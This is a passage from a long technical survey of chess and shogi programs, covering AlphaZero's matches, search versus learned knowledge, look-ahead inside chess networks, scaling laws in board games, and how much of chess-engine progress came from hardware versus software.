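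AlphaZero then played 100 games against each program at one minute per move. In chess, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and all but three of its wins came with the white pieces. In shogi, it beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second in chess and 40,000 in shogi, compared with 70 million for Stockfish and 35 million for Elmo.

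Silver and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the network, which focuses the search on a few promising moves, as Shannon proposed for type B programs. They also suggest that averaging might suit a neural network better than minimax. A network sometimes scores a position badly wrong, and minimax can carry the largest of these errors to the root, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. But such errors can't generally prevent alpha-beta search from working with neural networks, since Stockfish and several shogi programs have combined the two very successfully.

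### The objections and the rematch

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move, so it couldn't save time on easy moves for difficult ones. The version used was a year old and had no opening book. The two programs also ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether the match was even.

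Stockfish's transposition table was also small. Its one gigabyte could hold about 100 million entries, but Stockfish searched about 4.2 billion positions per move. In later tests by Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 lost 67 Elo in four-minute games when they cut its table from 256 megabytes to 2, and 95 Elo when they cut it to 1. By a rough calculation, the two smaller tables were about as overloaded as the one in the AlphaZero match. The tests used a different version and unbalanced openings, but a loss of this size would be a large part of AlphaZero's 100-point lead.

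A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a rematch of 1,000 games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with a 32-gigabyte hash table, as in a leading computer tournament. The last column of the table converts each score to Elo.

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | AlphaZero's lead |
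| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, first match | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64.0% | 100 |
| Chess, rematch | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57.5% | 52 |
| Shogi, first match | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91.0% | 402 |

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in chess fell by about half between the first match and the second. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (roughly 68 to 134 Elo for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second), so the critics were probably right that the first match's conditions had hurt Stockfish. AlphaZero still won under fair conditions, and it also won by a large margin against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book.

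AlphaZero's and Stockfish's hardware is hard to compare fairly because AlphaZero used four of Google's chips, which Stockfish cannot use. A comparison at equal cost or equal power could come out differently.

AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo under the longer time limit. It won 98.2% when it moved first, which implies about 84% when it moved second. It also beat Aperyqhapaq, another strong program, and Elmo again in the much faster games used at the championship.

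### Strength and thinking time

In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues plotted the strength of all three programs against thinking time, starting from 40 milliseconds per move. They reported that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo, and took this as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess and shogi. Stockfish's small hash table weakens the comparison in chess. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish could fill the table within a second or two, so its curve may have flattened because the table was full rather than because of alpha-beta search.

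The second paper reports matches in which Stockfish and Elmo had their full time and only AlphaZero's was reduced. With a tenth of the time, AlphaZero still beat Stockfish, searching about 1/10,000 as many positions. With a hundredth of the time, it won 46% of its games against Elmo, searching about 1/40,000 as many positions.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much AlphaZero gained from each doubling of its thinking time. In shogi, going from 1/100 of the time to the full time, or 6.6 doublings, raised its share of wins from 46% to 91.2%. That is a gain of about 430 Elo, or an average of 65 Elo per doubling. In chess, AlphaZero led by 52 Elo with full time and was still ahead with a tenth of the time, or 3.3 fewer doublings, so each doubling added less than 16 Elo on average.

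### Recent championships

Alpha-beta programs with small networks now compete with programs that follow AlphaZero's approach. *将棋AIの進化と最前線*, a set of slides by the shogi programmers Shiba and Noda, divides current programs into those that run on ordinary processors and those that run on graphics processors. The graphics-processor program dlshogi won the championship in 2022 and 2023. Takizawa (2024) reports in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* that dlshogi came second in 2024 to a program called "Hey, you wanna be a CSA member?" (the CSA is the Computer Shogi Association). Noda, who had brought the efficiently updatable network to Stockfish, was on the winning team.

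The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* reports that a newcomer called Hisui won against a field of 55 programs in May 2026, taking the title on a tiebreak after finishing level with Ryfamate on five wins. In the final league of eight programs, the side moving first scored 83.9%, which is 23.5 points from 28 games if each pair met once. With so few games, the true figure could be from about 70 to 98%, but the advantage is clearly much larger than in Heinz's chess experiment, where White scored 51.4% between identical copies of Fritz.

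### Whether few draws mean weaker diminishing returns

In March 2026, Blass asked which game's programs gain most from doubled speed. Another forum member, chrisw, suggested shogi because it becomes more complex with depth, but gave no data. AlphaZero's results support ranking shogi above chess, since a doubling gained it at least four times as much Elo in shogi as in chess.

Draws probably explain much of this difference. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in the chess rematch, and if the draws were excluded, its lead would be about 565 Elo instead of 52. AlphaZero may also have been further from perfect play in shogi than in chess, leaving more mistakes for extra search to correct. The two explanations are hard to separate without draw counts from matches at several time limits.

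An average of 65 Elo per doubling also can't show whether the gain shrinks as searches grow, because the first of the 6.6 doublings may have gained far more than the last. A low draw rate is no reason to expect a constant gain. Go has almost no draws, but MoGo gained far less from each doubling as its searches grew.

Shogi's first-move advantage can hide differences in strength, much as draws do in chess. Suppose moving first is worth 287 Elo, so that the first player scores 84% between equal programs, and one program is 100 Elo stronger. The stronger program then scores about 90% when it moves first and 25% when it moves second, for an overall score of 58%, which looks like a lead of only 55 Elo. If the first player scored 98% between equal programs, the same 100 Elo difference would look like a lead of 8 Elo.

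If shogi is a forced win for the first player, two nearly perfect programs that take turns moving first would each win one game in almost every pair. Extra computation would then hardly change the match score, even with no draws. Counting only the pairs that one program wins would help, as it does in chess, but testers would need more and more games to find such pairs.

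## Knowledge in place of depth

Perfect judgement would make deep search unnecessary, and a complete search would make judgement unnecessary. Junghanns and Schaeffer place real programs between these two extremes, where a program that knows less has to search more to play equally well. They tested this in chess, Othello and checkers with a measure that they called the "noisy oracle". (An oracle always gives the right answer, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong.)

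Faster hardware lets a program add knowledge without giving up as much depth. *Computer Chess and Search* gives the example of Blitz, which at first saved time by discarding some moves in every position after a quick evaluation. On a Cray supercomputer, it could search all the moves and still keep much of its chess knowledge that was slow to compute.

### Hitech and Lotech

Researchers can measure how much search depth a program's knowledge is worth by removing the knowledge and seeing how much deeper the program must then search to play equally well. Hans Berliner's group did this in 1990 with its chess machine Hitech and Lotech, a copy without most of Hitech's chess knowledge. Each had six versions, searching from 4 to 9 plies, and all twelve played one another in matches of 16 games.

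Lotech gained 232 Elo from each extra ply, while Hitech gained 195. This may be because a deeper search has more mistakes to correct in a program that makes more of them. If an extra ply prevents 30% of mistakes, a program that errs on 20 moves in 100 avoids six mistakes, while one that errs on five avoids one or two.

With only 16 games per match, however, the difference between 232 and 195 may be due to chance. In a newsgroup thread started by Jouni Uski, Robert Hyatt remembered the opposite result, with Hitech gaining more from depth. Andreas Junghanns would draw no conclusions from the data, because there were few games, one crucial result was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly. His group had used measures other than match scores and found that programs with worse knowledge gain more from search, and that their returns diminish later.

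*Are there engine limitations that provide insight into importance of tactical training?*, a forum thread started by Chris Lott, describes a later experiment with far more games. The programmer CRoberson recalls cutting the evaluation function of the program Telepath back to what programs had in the 1980s. The stripped version searched three plies deeper, presumably because its evaluation was faster, but its rating fell from around 2,600 to around 2,000. Telepath played 1,000 games, and Hyatt repeated the experiment with Crafty over 32,000 games.

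CRoberson was writing more than a decade after the event, so the numbers are rough. Taken at face value, the newer knowledge was worth three plies plus 600 Elo. On the curve that Daniel Shawul fitted to his program Scorpio, gaining 600 Elo through depth alone takes about 1.8 times as many plies, so a program that already searches 15 would have to reach 27. With an effective branching factor of 2, those 12 plies take about 4,000 times as much computation. (Scorpio's curve comes from self-play at 15 plies or fewer, so the true factor could be very different.)

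### Chess without search

A good enough neural network can replace most of the search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European Go champion two years earlier. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to reproduce Stockfish's judgement without Stockfish's search.

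Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The searches would have taken 24 years if run one after another. A transformer learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During a game, it scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without generating any of the opponent's replies.

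In blitz games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because the transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.3% of them began from a position in the training data.

Against other programs on the site, the transformer's rating was 2,299, almost 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. People resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the transformer more chances to spoil a win. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

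The table gives results from a separate tournament among programs, with 400 games per pair. A policy-network player plays the move the network rates most probable. A value-network player looks one ply ahead, scoring the position after each legal move, about 30 positions.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
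| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

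A better network can replace much of the search. Leela's value network, with about 30 evaluations per move, came within 52 Elo points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. But the better network also benefits from search. Using 400 simulations added 440 points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's, so Leela gained almost as much even though it started more than 400 points higher.

The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its tournament rating was 171 Elo points lower. A puzzle has a solution and lasts only a few moves, while a full game gives a player dozens of chances to make a mistake. The transformer was trained on Stockfish's evaluations but rated 412 points below it, so it would be expected to score about 8.5% against Stockfish.

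Increasing the number of parameters from 9 million to 136 million raised the rating by 234 Elo, or about 60 per doubling, and the next doubling added 40. Each rating has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the smaller gain is too little evidence of diminishing returns. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish.

The transformer also needed a little help from search to turn winning positions into wins. Its only input is the current position, and it rates a forced mate in three moves and one in five as equally certain wins. It could therefore switch back and forth between two winning plans until the game was drawn. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the transformer's five best moves whenever all five had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won.

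Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and the Leela team described ChessFormer, a transformer with a design adapted to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, ChessFormers play better than their own networks of similar size and use less computation. Ruoss's team had used a standard design because it wanted to know whether a network could approximate a search, not to build the strongest possible program.

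### Look-ahead inside the network

A program without explicit search might still work out future moves inside its network. A transformer processes a position in layers, each of which uses the results of the one before, so later layers could in principle build on moves that earlier layers had found. Ruoss and colleagues tested small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The networks with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, the one with eight solved 80%, and those with 16 and 32 did no better than about 81%. This fits the idea that the network needs several successive steps, but more layers also help with many tasks that don't involve looking ahead.

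Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied a transformer version of Leela's policy network, which keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. They tested it on puzzles that had a single best line of play and that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not.

In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied the internal values for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. The drop was small for most squares but large for the square to which the player would move two plies later, after the opponent's reply. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares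 of later moves to those of earlier ones.

A small separate model, trained to read the player's move after next from the network's internal values, was right in 92% of the puzzles. This result alone would show only that the network stores the information, but the copying experiment shows that its choice of move depends on it.

Jenner and colleagues showed that the network looks ahead along one line of play, in positions they had selected because the solution depends on later moves. They did not test whether it compares several lines, as a search does. In a follow-up study of the same type of network, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead and of more than one line. How far ahead the traces went varied greatly between positions.

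*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), by Elias Sandmann and colleagues, examines which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, the middle layers had the correct solution, but the last layers replaced it with another move. An explicit search can follow the rejected move and find that it wins. It can also continue for as long as there is time, while the network performs the same number of steps in every position.

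### What search adds to a small network

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) measures one network with and without search over an unusually wide range. The 6.3-million-parameter network learned by AlphaZero's method, starting from random play. Training took 2.5 days on eight graphics cards and cost $43.20 to run. The network's ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of nodes per move.

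| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (network alone) | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 Elo, half of it from the first hundred searches. The last three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 50 points, so the fall from 469 to 189 is too large to be chance, but the fall from 189 to 137 could be.

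The two largest searches also followed 4 and 16 lines at once to save time, so the program chose each line without knowing the results of the others. In a test at 1,000 searches, this lowered the program's rating by 19 and 45 Elo, although both losses were within the margin of error. Following several lines at once may account for a small part of the flattening.

A much smaller network, with 470,000 parameters, shows how hard it is to replace knowledge with search. It learned from the large network's stored training positions, a method called distillation. The small network reached 2,697 Elo with 10,000 searches per move and 2,873 with 100,000. The large network was about as strong as the small network's best result with only 1,000 searches per move, and 241 points stronger with 10,000.

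The small network therefore needed about 100 times as many searches to make up for having one-thirteenth as many parameters. If the time per search were proportional to the number of parameters, its 100,000 searches would take as long as about 7,500 by the large network, and the large network would play roughly 200 Elo better. Actual times depend on more than the number of parameters, but reaching this level clearly took less computation with better knowledge than with more search.

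The small network gained 176 Elo from its last tenfold increase in search, and the large one gained 137. Junghanns would expect the program with less knowledge to gain more, but the difference is again within the margin of error. Even if the small network kept gaining 176 Elo from every tenfold increase, it would still need more than 100 times as many searches to reach 3,251.

Adding parameters doesn't always add knowledge. When the self-play study continued with a network larger than the 6.3-million-parameter one, the new network matched the smaller one's strength but did not surpass it. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) reports a similar result for another small network. Making it 1.4 to 2 times as large had no measurable effect, while eight times as much training data gained about 90 Elo. With the network unchanged, searching 800 simulations per move gained 286 Elo, and the next four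 doublings of the simulation count gained about 58 Elo each.

By these figures, fewer than two doublings of search raised the rating as much as eight times the data did. But the individual ratings have margins of error of 76 to 115 points, so the gain per doubling, which looks steady at 58 points, could be slowly declining.

Alsakka also tried alpha-beta search with the same kind of network. Searching one ply ahead made the program slightly weaker, if anything, because it would capture a defended piece when the search stopped before the recapture. Searching four plies gained 238 Elo and six plies gained 447, but a seventh added nothing.

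### Training in place of search

A network gets its knowledge from training, which also takes computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws, and the board can be any size. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each network was.

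Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training, and had them play about 700 million games. On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

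All of these networks searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9-by-9 board and found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. At that rate, a network that needs 225 nodes per move to reach a certain rating would need 15 with ten times as much training. With a hundred times as much, it would need only one, and further training could not reduce the search any more.

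Whether longer training or more search takes less total computation depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens on every move. Suppose the original training took as much computation as choosing a million moves at 225 nodes each. Training ten times as long adds the computation of another nine million such moves and saves 14/15 of the computation on each later move. The savings equal the extra training computation after about 9.6 million moves.

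Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that training could replace it so easily. A possible explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might arise.

More search cannot make up for an arbitrarily weak network. In Hex, a program's rating with a given network rises with the size of the search and then levels off, far below perfect play if the network is poorly trained.

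### The random-draw model

Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's training computation wins about two thirds of the games. The same result holds in a simple game, which Jones credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins.

If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player holds 200 of them and wins with a probability of 200/300, or two thirds. In general, a player with computation C1 beats a player with C2 with the probability

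C1 / (C1 + C2)

A program with ten times as much computation as its opponent wins 10 games in 11, which is a lead of 400 Elo. The lead depends only on the ratio between the two programs' computation, so every doubling adds 120 Elo.

Jones suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, so that the program with the best single strategy wins, but said the model's match with the results could be a coincidence. The match is also only approximate, because the model implies that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of games, while a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase means 150 Elo per doubling, or 70% of games. The model also has no equivalent of perfect play, so it can only describe the range in which ratings are still rising.

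Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated this kind of measurement in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. To compare games, Neumann and Gros add an exponent α to the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (C2/C1)^α)

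With α = 1, this is the random-draw model. A larger α means that extra computation wins more games.

| Game | α | Elo per tenfold increase in training | Score with twice the training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random-draw model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

In Connect Four and Pentago, a program needs about 3.5 times as much training computation as its opponent, rather than twice as much, to score two thirds, so the rule of two thirds does not hold for all board games. The straight-line rise in Elo also appeared in both games and continued almost to perfect play.

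Neumann and Gros can't explain why Hex has a much larger exponent. The networks differ as well as the games, because Jones varied both the number and width of the layers while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. Draws may also contribute, since they are possible in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex.

Their networks also improved steadily with size, as long as each had enough training. Doubling the number of parameters gave an expected score of about 65% against the smaller network. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around a board, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not already reached perfect play at the size where ratings began to fall.

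Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the positions the networks learned from. In Connect Four and Pentago, games branch out, so each late position is rare. In checkers and Oware, many games end in the same few positions, so these appear very often in the training data. The largest networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging early positions, where a mistake matters more.

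## Faster computers and better programs

Chess programs have become stronger through better software and faster computers, and rating lists rarely separate the two effects. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose list goes back to 1984, moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, together these changes put the top rating about four years ahead of its trend. The list alone can't show how much of the jump came from each.

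In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, the AI researcher behind the random-draw model, added a third possible cause, which is that new software may be better only on new computers. A pruning rule that helps in a 20-ply search can be useless or harmful in a 4-ply one, as Stockfish 8's heavy defeat by ProDeo at four plies suggests.

Christiano wanted to forecast how quickly software would improve if far more work went into it, particularly work by AI systems. If new programs mostly take advantage of faster computers, extra programming effort without faster computers would improve them less than the history of chess ratings suggests.

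### Christiano's two matches

Christiano proposed taking two leading programs from very different years and asking two questions:

- At the old computer's speed, how little computation does the new program need to match the old one?
- At the new computer's speed, how much computation does the old program need to match the new one?

Suppose the new program needs only 1/100 as much computation as the old one in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times as much as the new one in the second. The new software is then worth a factor of 100 at the level of play the old program was built for. The remaining factor of 100 in the second match comes from the new program being better suited to fast computers. If the old program needed only 100 times as much computation in the second match, there would be no sign of such adaptation.

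Christiano suggested testing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and a 2021 version of Stockfish, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Nobody has published the results of both matches for one pair of programs under all the proposed conditions, but several experiments come close.

### Old programs on new computers

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good processor for under $1,000 searched about 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, a factor of 8. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, so faster hardware alone would not have made up the difference.

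Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo when given 8 times as much computation. The gap between the two versions was 379 Elo on the CCRL rating list and 631 in the Stockfish project's self-play tests. Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps and concluded that faster computers explain 30 to 50% of the progress.

That conclusion leaves the hardware gain out of the total, because both gaps compare Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on equal computers and so measure only the software. Moving from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer gains 189 Elo from the hardware, plus 379 from the software by the rating list or 631 by the project's tests. Hardware therefore accounts for 33% of the total gain (189/568) by the rating list and 23% (189/820) by the project's tests.

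Self-play probably inflates the larger gap, and draws may shrink the smaller one. Counting doublings avoids both problems. The factor of 8 from hardware is three doublings and the factor of 32 from better programs is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 37.5%.

Hippke also slowed Stockfish 13 down until it was level with Stockfish 3. Stockfish 13 then needed 375,000 nodes per move and Stockfish 3 needed 10 million, a factor of 27. This is close to 32, so the newer version shows little sign of having been specially adapted to faster computers. But this match had only ten games, and the experiments with more games covered only fast time limits.

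For a longer interval, Hippke used Rebel 6, a leading program from 1996. At equal computation, it lost all 1,000 games of a first match against Stockfish 14, a result that cannot show how much weaker it was. In a second match, against Stockfish 13, it drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 Elo behind, give or take 63. To play evenly with Stockfish searching 20,000 nodes per move, Rebel needed 16 million, or 800 times as many.

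SSDF had rated Rebel 6 at 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 13 had a CCRL rating of 3,630 at the speed of the match, and subtracting the 941-point difference between the programs gives Rebel a rating of 2,689 on the new computer. By this calculation, about 200 times as much computation added 274 Elo to Rebel's rating, or 23% of the total improvement of 1,215. Hippke attributed the low share to diminishing returns, which reduce hardware's contribution over longer periods.

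But 274 Elo seems too low. It amounts to 36 Elo per doubling, while ProDeo, a later program by Rebel's author, still gained 88 to 127 per doubling in the 2021 matches. The two ratings also come from different lists, whose scales have no fixed relation. If Rebel gained 90 Elo per doubling, faster hardware would have added about 680 Elo, or 42% of the total gain. The 941-point gap comes from a direct match, so it doesn't depend on comparing ratings from different lists.

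Other testers have given old programs very large amounts of extra time:

- Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran that program on a phone about 50 times slower than the desktop computer of its opponent, Deep Shredder 10 from 2006. Komodo won 5–1, though six games are too few to measure the gap.
- In the forum thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), Roman Zhukov posted a test in which Fruit 2.1 from 2005 had 1,000 times as much time as a Stockfish from April 2020, which still had no neural network. Fruit lost badly.
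- Kovaci (2026), in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave Houdini 6 fifteen minutes per game and Stockfish 18 nine seconds. Stockfish scored 65.5 out of 100. Against 20 other recent programs with nine seconds each, Houdini scored 52.5% in its first 240 games.

How much less search a newer program needs to match an older one depends heavily on how well both are playing. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Kominek estimated that Stockfish 17.1 with about 8,000 nodes per move plays as well as the early version 1.9.1 with 4 million, a factor of 500. With 32,000 nodes, it matches the old version's 256 million, a factor of 8,000. To reach the higher level, the new program needs four times as many nodes and the old one needs 64 times as many. These figures are rough because Kominek inferred them from matches at fixed depths and typical node counts, and the higher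 factor is extrapolated one ply beyond the matches. The comparison of Stockfish 14 and 17 shows the same trend, with the equivalent time odds rising from 6 to 16 in longer games.

### New programs on old computers

If Stockfish plays better than Rebel with 1/800 of the computation or slightly more, computers were fast enough to play much stronger chess long before anyone wrote the programs for it. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an earlier post by Hippke, calls this a *hardware overhang*. Existing computers can run the better software as soon as it is written.

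Hippke measured how Stockfish 8 weakened as it searched fewer nodes, and matched the node counts to old computers. On a 300 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary home computer in 1997, its rating would have been about 3,000. Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer when it beat Kasparov that year. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486 processor from 1994.

The first estimate of the overhang relied on general processor benchmarks. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke instead used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors, which reduced the estimate from about 15 years to about ten. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997, while the programs actually available reached it in about 2006.

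The measured speeds make a rating near 3,000 plausible. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 nodes per second, or about 140,000 nodes per move at 22.5 seconds per move. Stockfish 8 was rated 2,977 with 137,000 nodes. The comparison with Kasparov is much less certain, because this rating comes from games between programs. The yearly ratings of older programs come from another list. The best programs were gaining about 50 Elo per year at the time, so an error of 100 Elo in connecting the lists would change the overhang by two years.

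Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 championship. Stockfish 8 would have won with about 1/50 of the computation. Newer hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more, by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware progress therefore halved the cost of reaching 1995 strength at least ten times, and software progress halved it fewer than six times. Software mattered more for reaching 2015 strength, because no practical amount of extra computation would have brought the old program to that level.

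The factors of 50 for Fritz at old speeds and 800 for Rebel at new speeds come closest to answering Christiano's two questions over 25 years. The difference between them suggests that newer programs are much better suited to fast computers. We can't use it to measure the effect, because the two comparisons use different old programs and different new ones, and Stockfish 13, unlike Stockfish 8, has a neural network.

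### Why the percentages depend on the order

The percentage of the progress attributed to hardware depends on the assumed order of the improvements. The table combines the Rebel estimates with Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8. The figure for Stockfish on the old computer lies between two of the measured points.

| Program | Old computer (90,000 nodes per move) | New computer (17.5 million nodes per move) | Gain from the computer |
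| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 | 432 |
| Gain from the program | 455 | 613 | |

The total improvement, from Rebel on the old computer to Stockfish on the new one, is 887 Elo. Hardware's share of this depends on which upgrade comes first, even though the same four ratings are used. If the new computer comes first, it adds 274 Elo and the program then adds 613, so hardware's share is 31%. If the new program comes first, it adds 455 and the computer then adds 432, so hardware's share is 49%.

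In this case, 158 Elo appear only when the new program runs on the new computer, and each calculation counts them toward whichever improvement is added second. Christiano's third cause, adaptation to faster computers, would have this effect.

The result depends on Rebel's doubtful gain of 274 Elo. If the true gain was 680, Rebel benefited more from the new computer than Stockfish did. Hardware's share would then be 53% if the computer were changed first and 33% if the program were changed first. The order matters unless both programs gained the same amount from the faster computer.

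### Memory and tuning

Old computers were slower and had less memory. Hippke's 2020 experiment gave Stockfish 8 a gigabyte of memory, which Hippke conceded in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* was "almost unheard of" on a 486. The transposition table probably didn't need that much, because at about ten bytes per entry, all the positions from a search of 90,000 nodes fit into one megabyte.

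Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that Stockfish's network needs more memory than a 1997 computer had, so the Stockfish 13 that beat Rebel could not have run on Rebel's original machine. Smaller networks might fit, and Zhukov mentions Minifish, a chess program with a neural evaluation that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes.

Christiano hoped to use whichever modern program works best on tiny computers, preferably one whose developers still work on that problem. In late 2024, FIDE and Google announced a contest for programs that don't need powerful computers. According to Pope's forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, the rules allowed 64 kilobytes for the program, 5 megabytes of memory and one processor core. But the core was modern, so the contest limited memory much more strictly than speed.

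Newer computers may have helped make a program strong even if it can run on an old one. In *The future of computer chess*, the programmer Chris Whittington argued that most software progress happened because memory and speed allowed it. The forum member syzygy replied that Stockfish without its network would run well on a 2005 computer and easily beat the programs of that time. But syzygy also said that the internet and the ability to test changes in many fast games had made the progress possible.

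Stockfish's developers have used matches of 20,000 fast games to measure the value of a single pruning rule. One such match takes about a week on one core, and the same searches would take about four years on a computer 200 times slower. The finished rule might be just as useful on the slow computer, but the developers could hardly have tuned it there.

Training a network takes even more computation. Stockfish's developers now train its network on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that would have taken too much computation to produce in the old program's time, because including it could greatly overstate what human programmers achieved. Stockfish 8 has no neural network, but it still benefited from years of testing on modern computers, so even the factor of 50 over Fritz includes some hardware progress.

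### Grace's study of chess and Go

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used historical records to estimate software's contribution, subtracting the approximate effect of faster hardware from overall progress. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo per year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half. Grace called the hardware estimates very noisy.

The 2008 change in the SSDF list shows how noisy estimates of the gain from faster hardware are. The new computers had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 Elo. After subtracting plausible amounts for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed only the remaining 0 to 30 Elo to the doubled speed, compared with the roughly 60 Elo per doubling in programmers' folklore.

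An earlier estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn credited faster computers with about 200 Elo for every extra ply that programs searched between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing in those 11 years. Yet between 2006 and Grace's study, new versions of Rybka gained more than 200 Elo on equal hardware.

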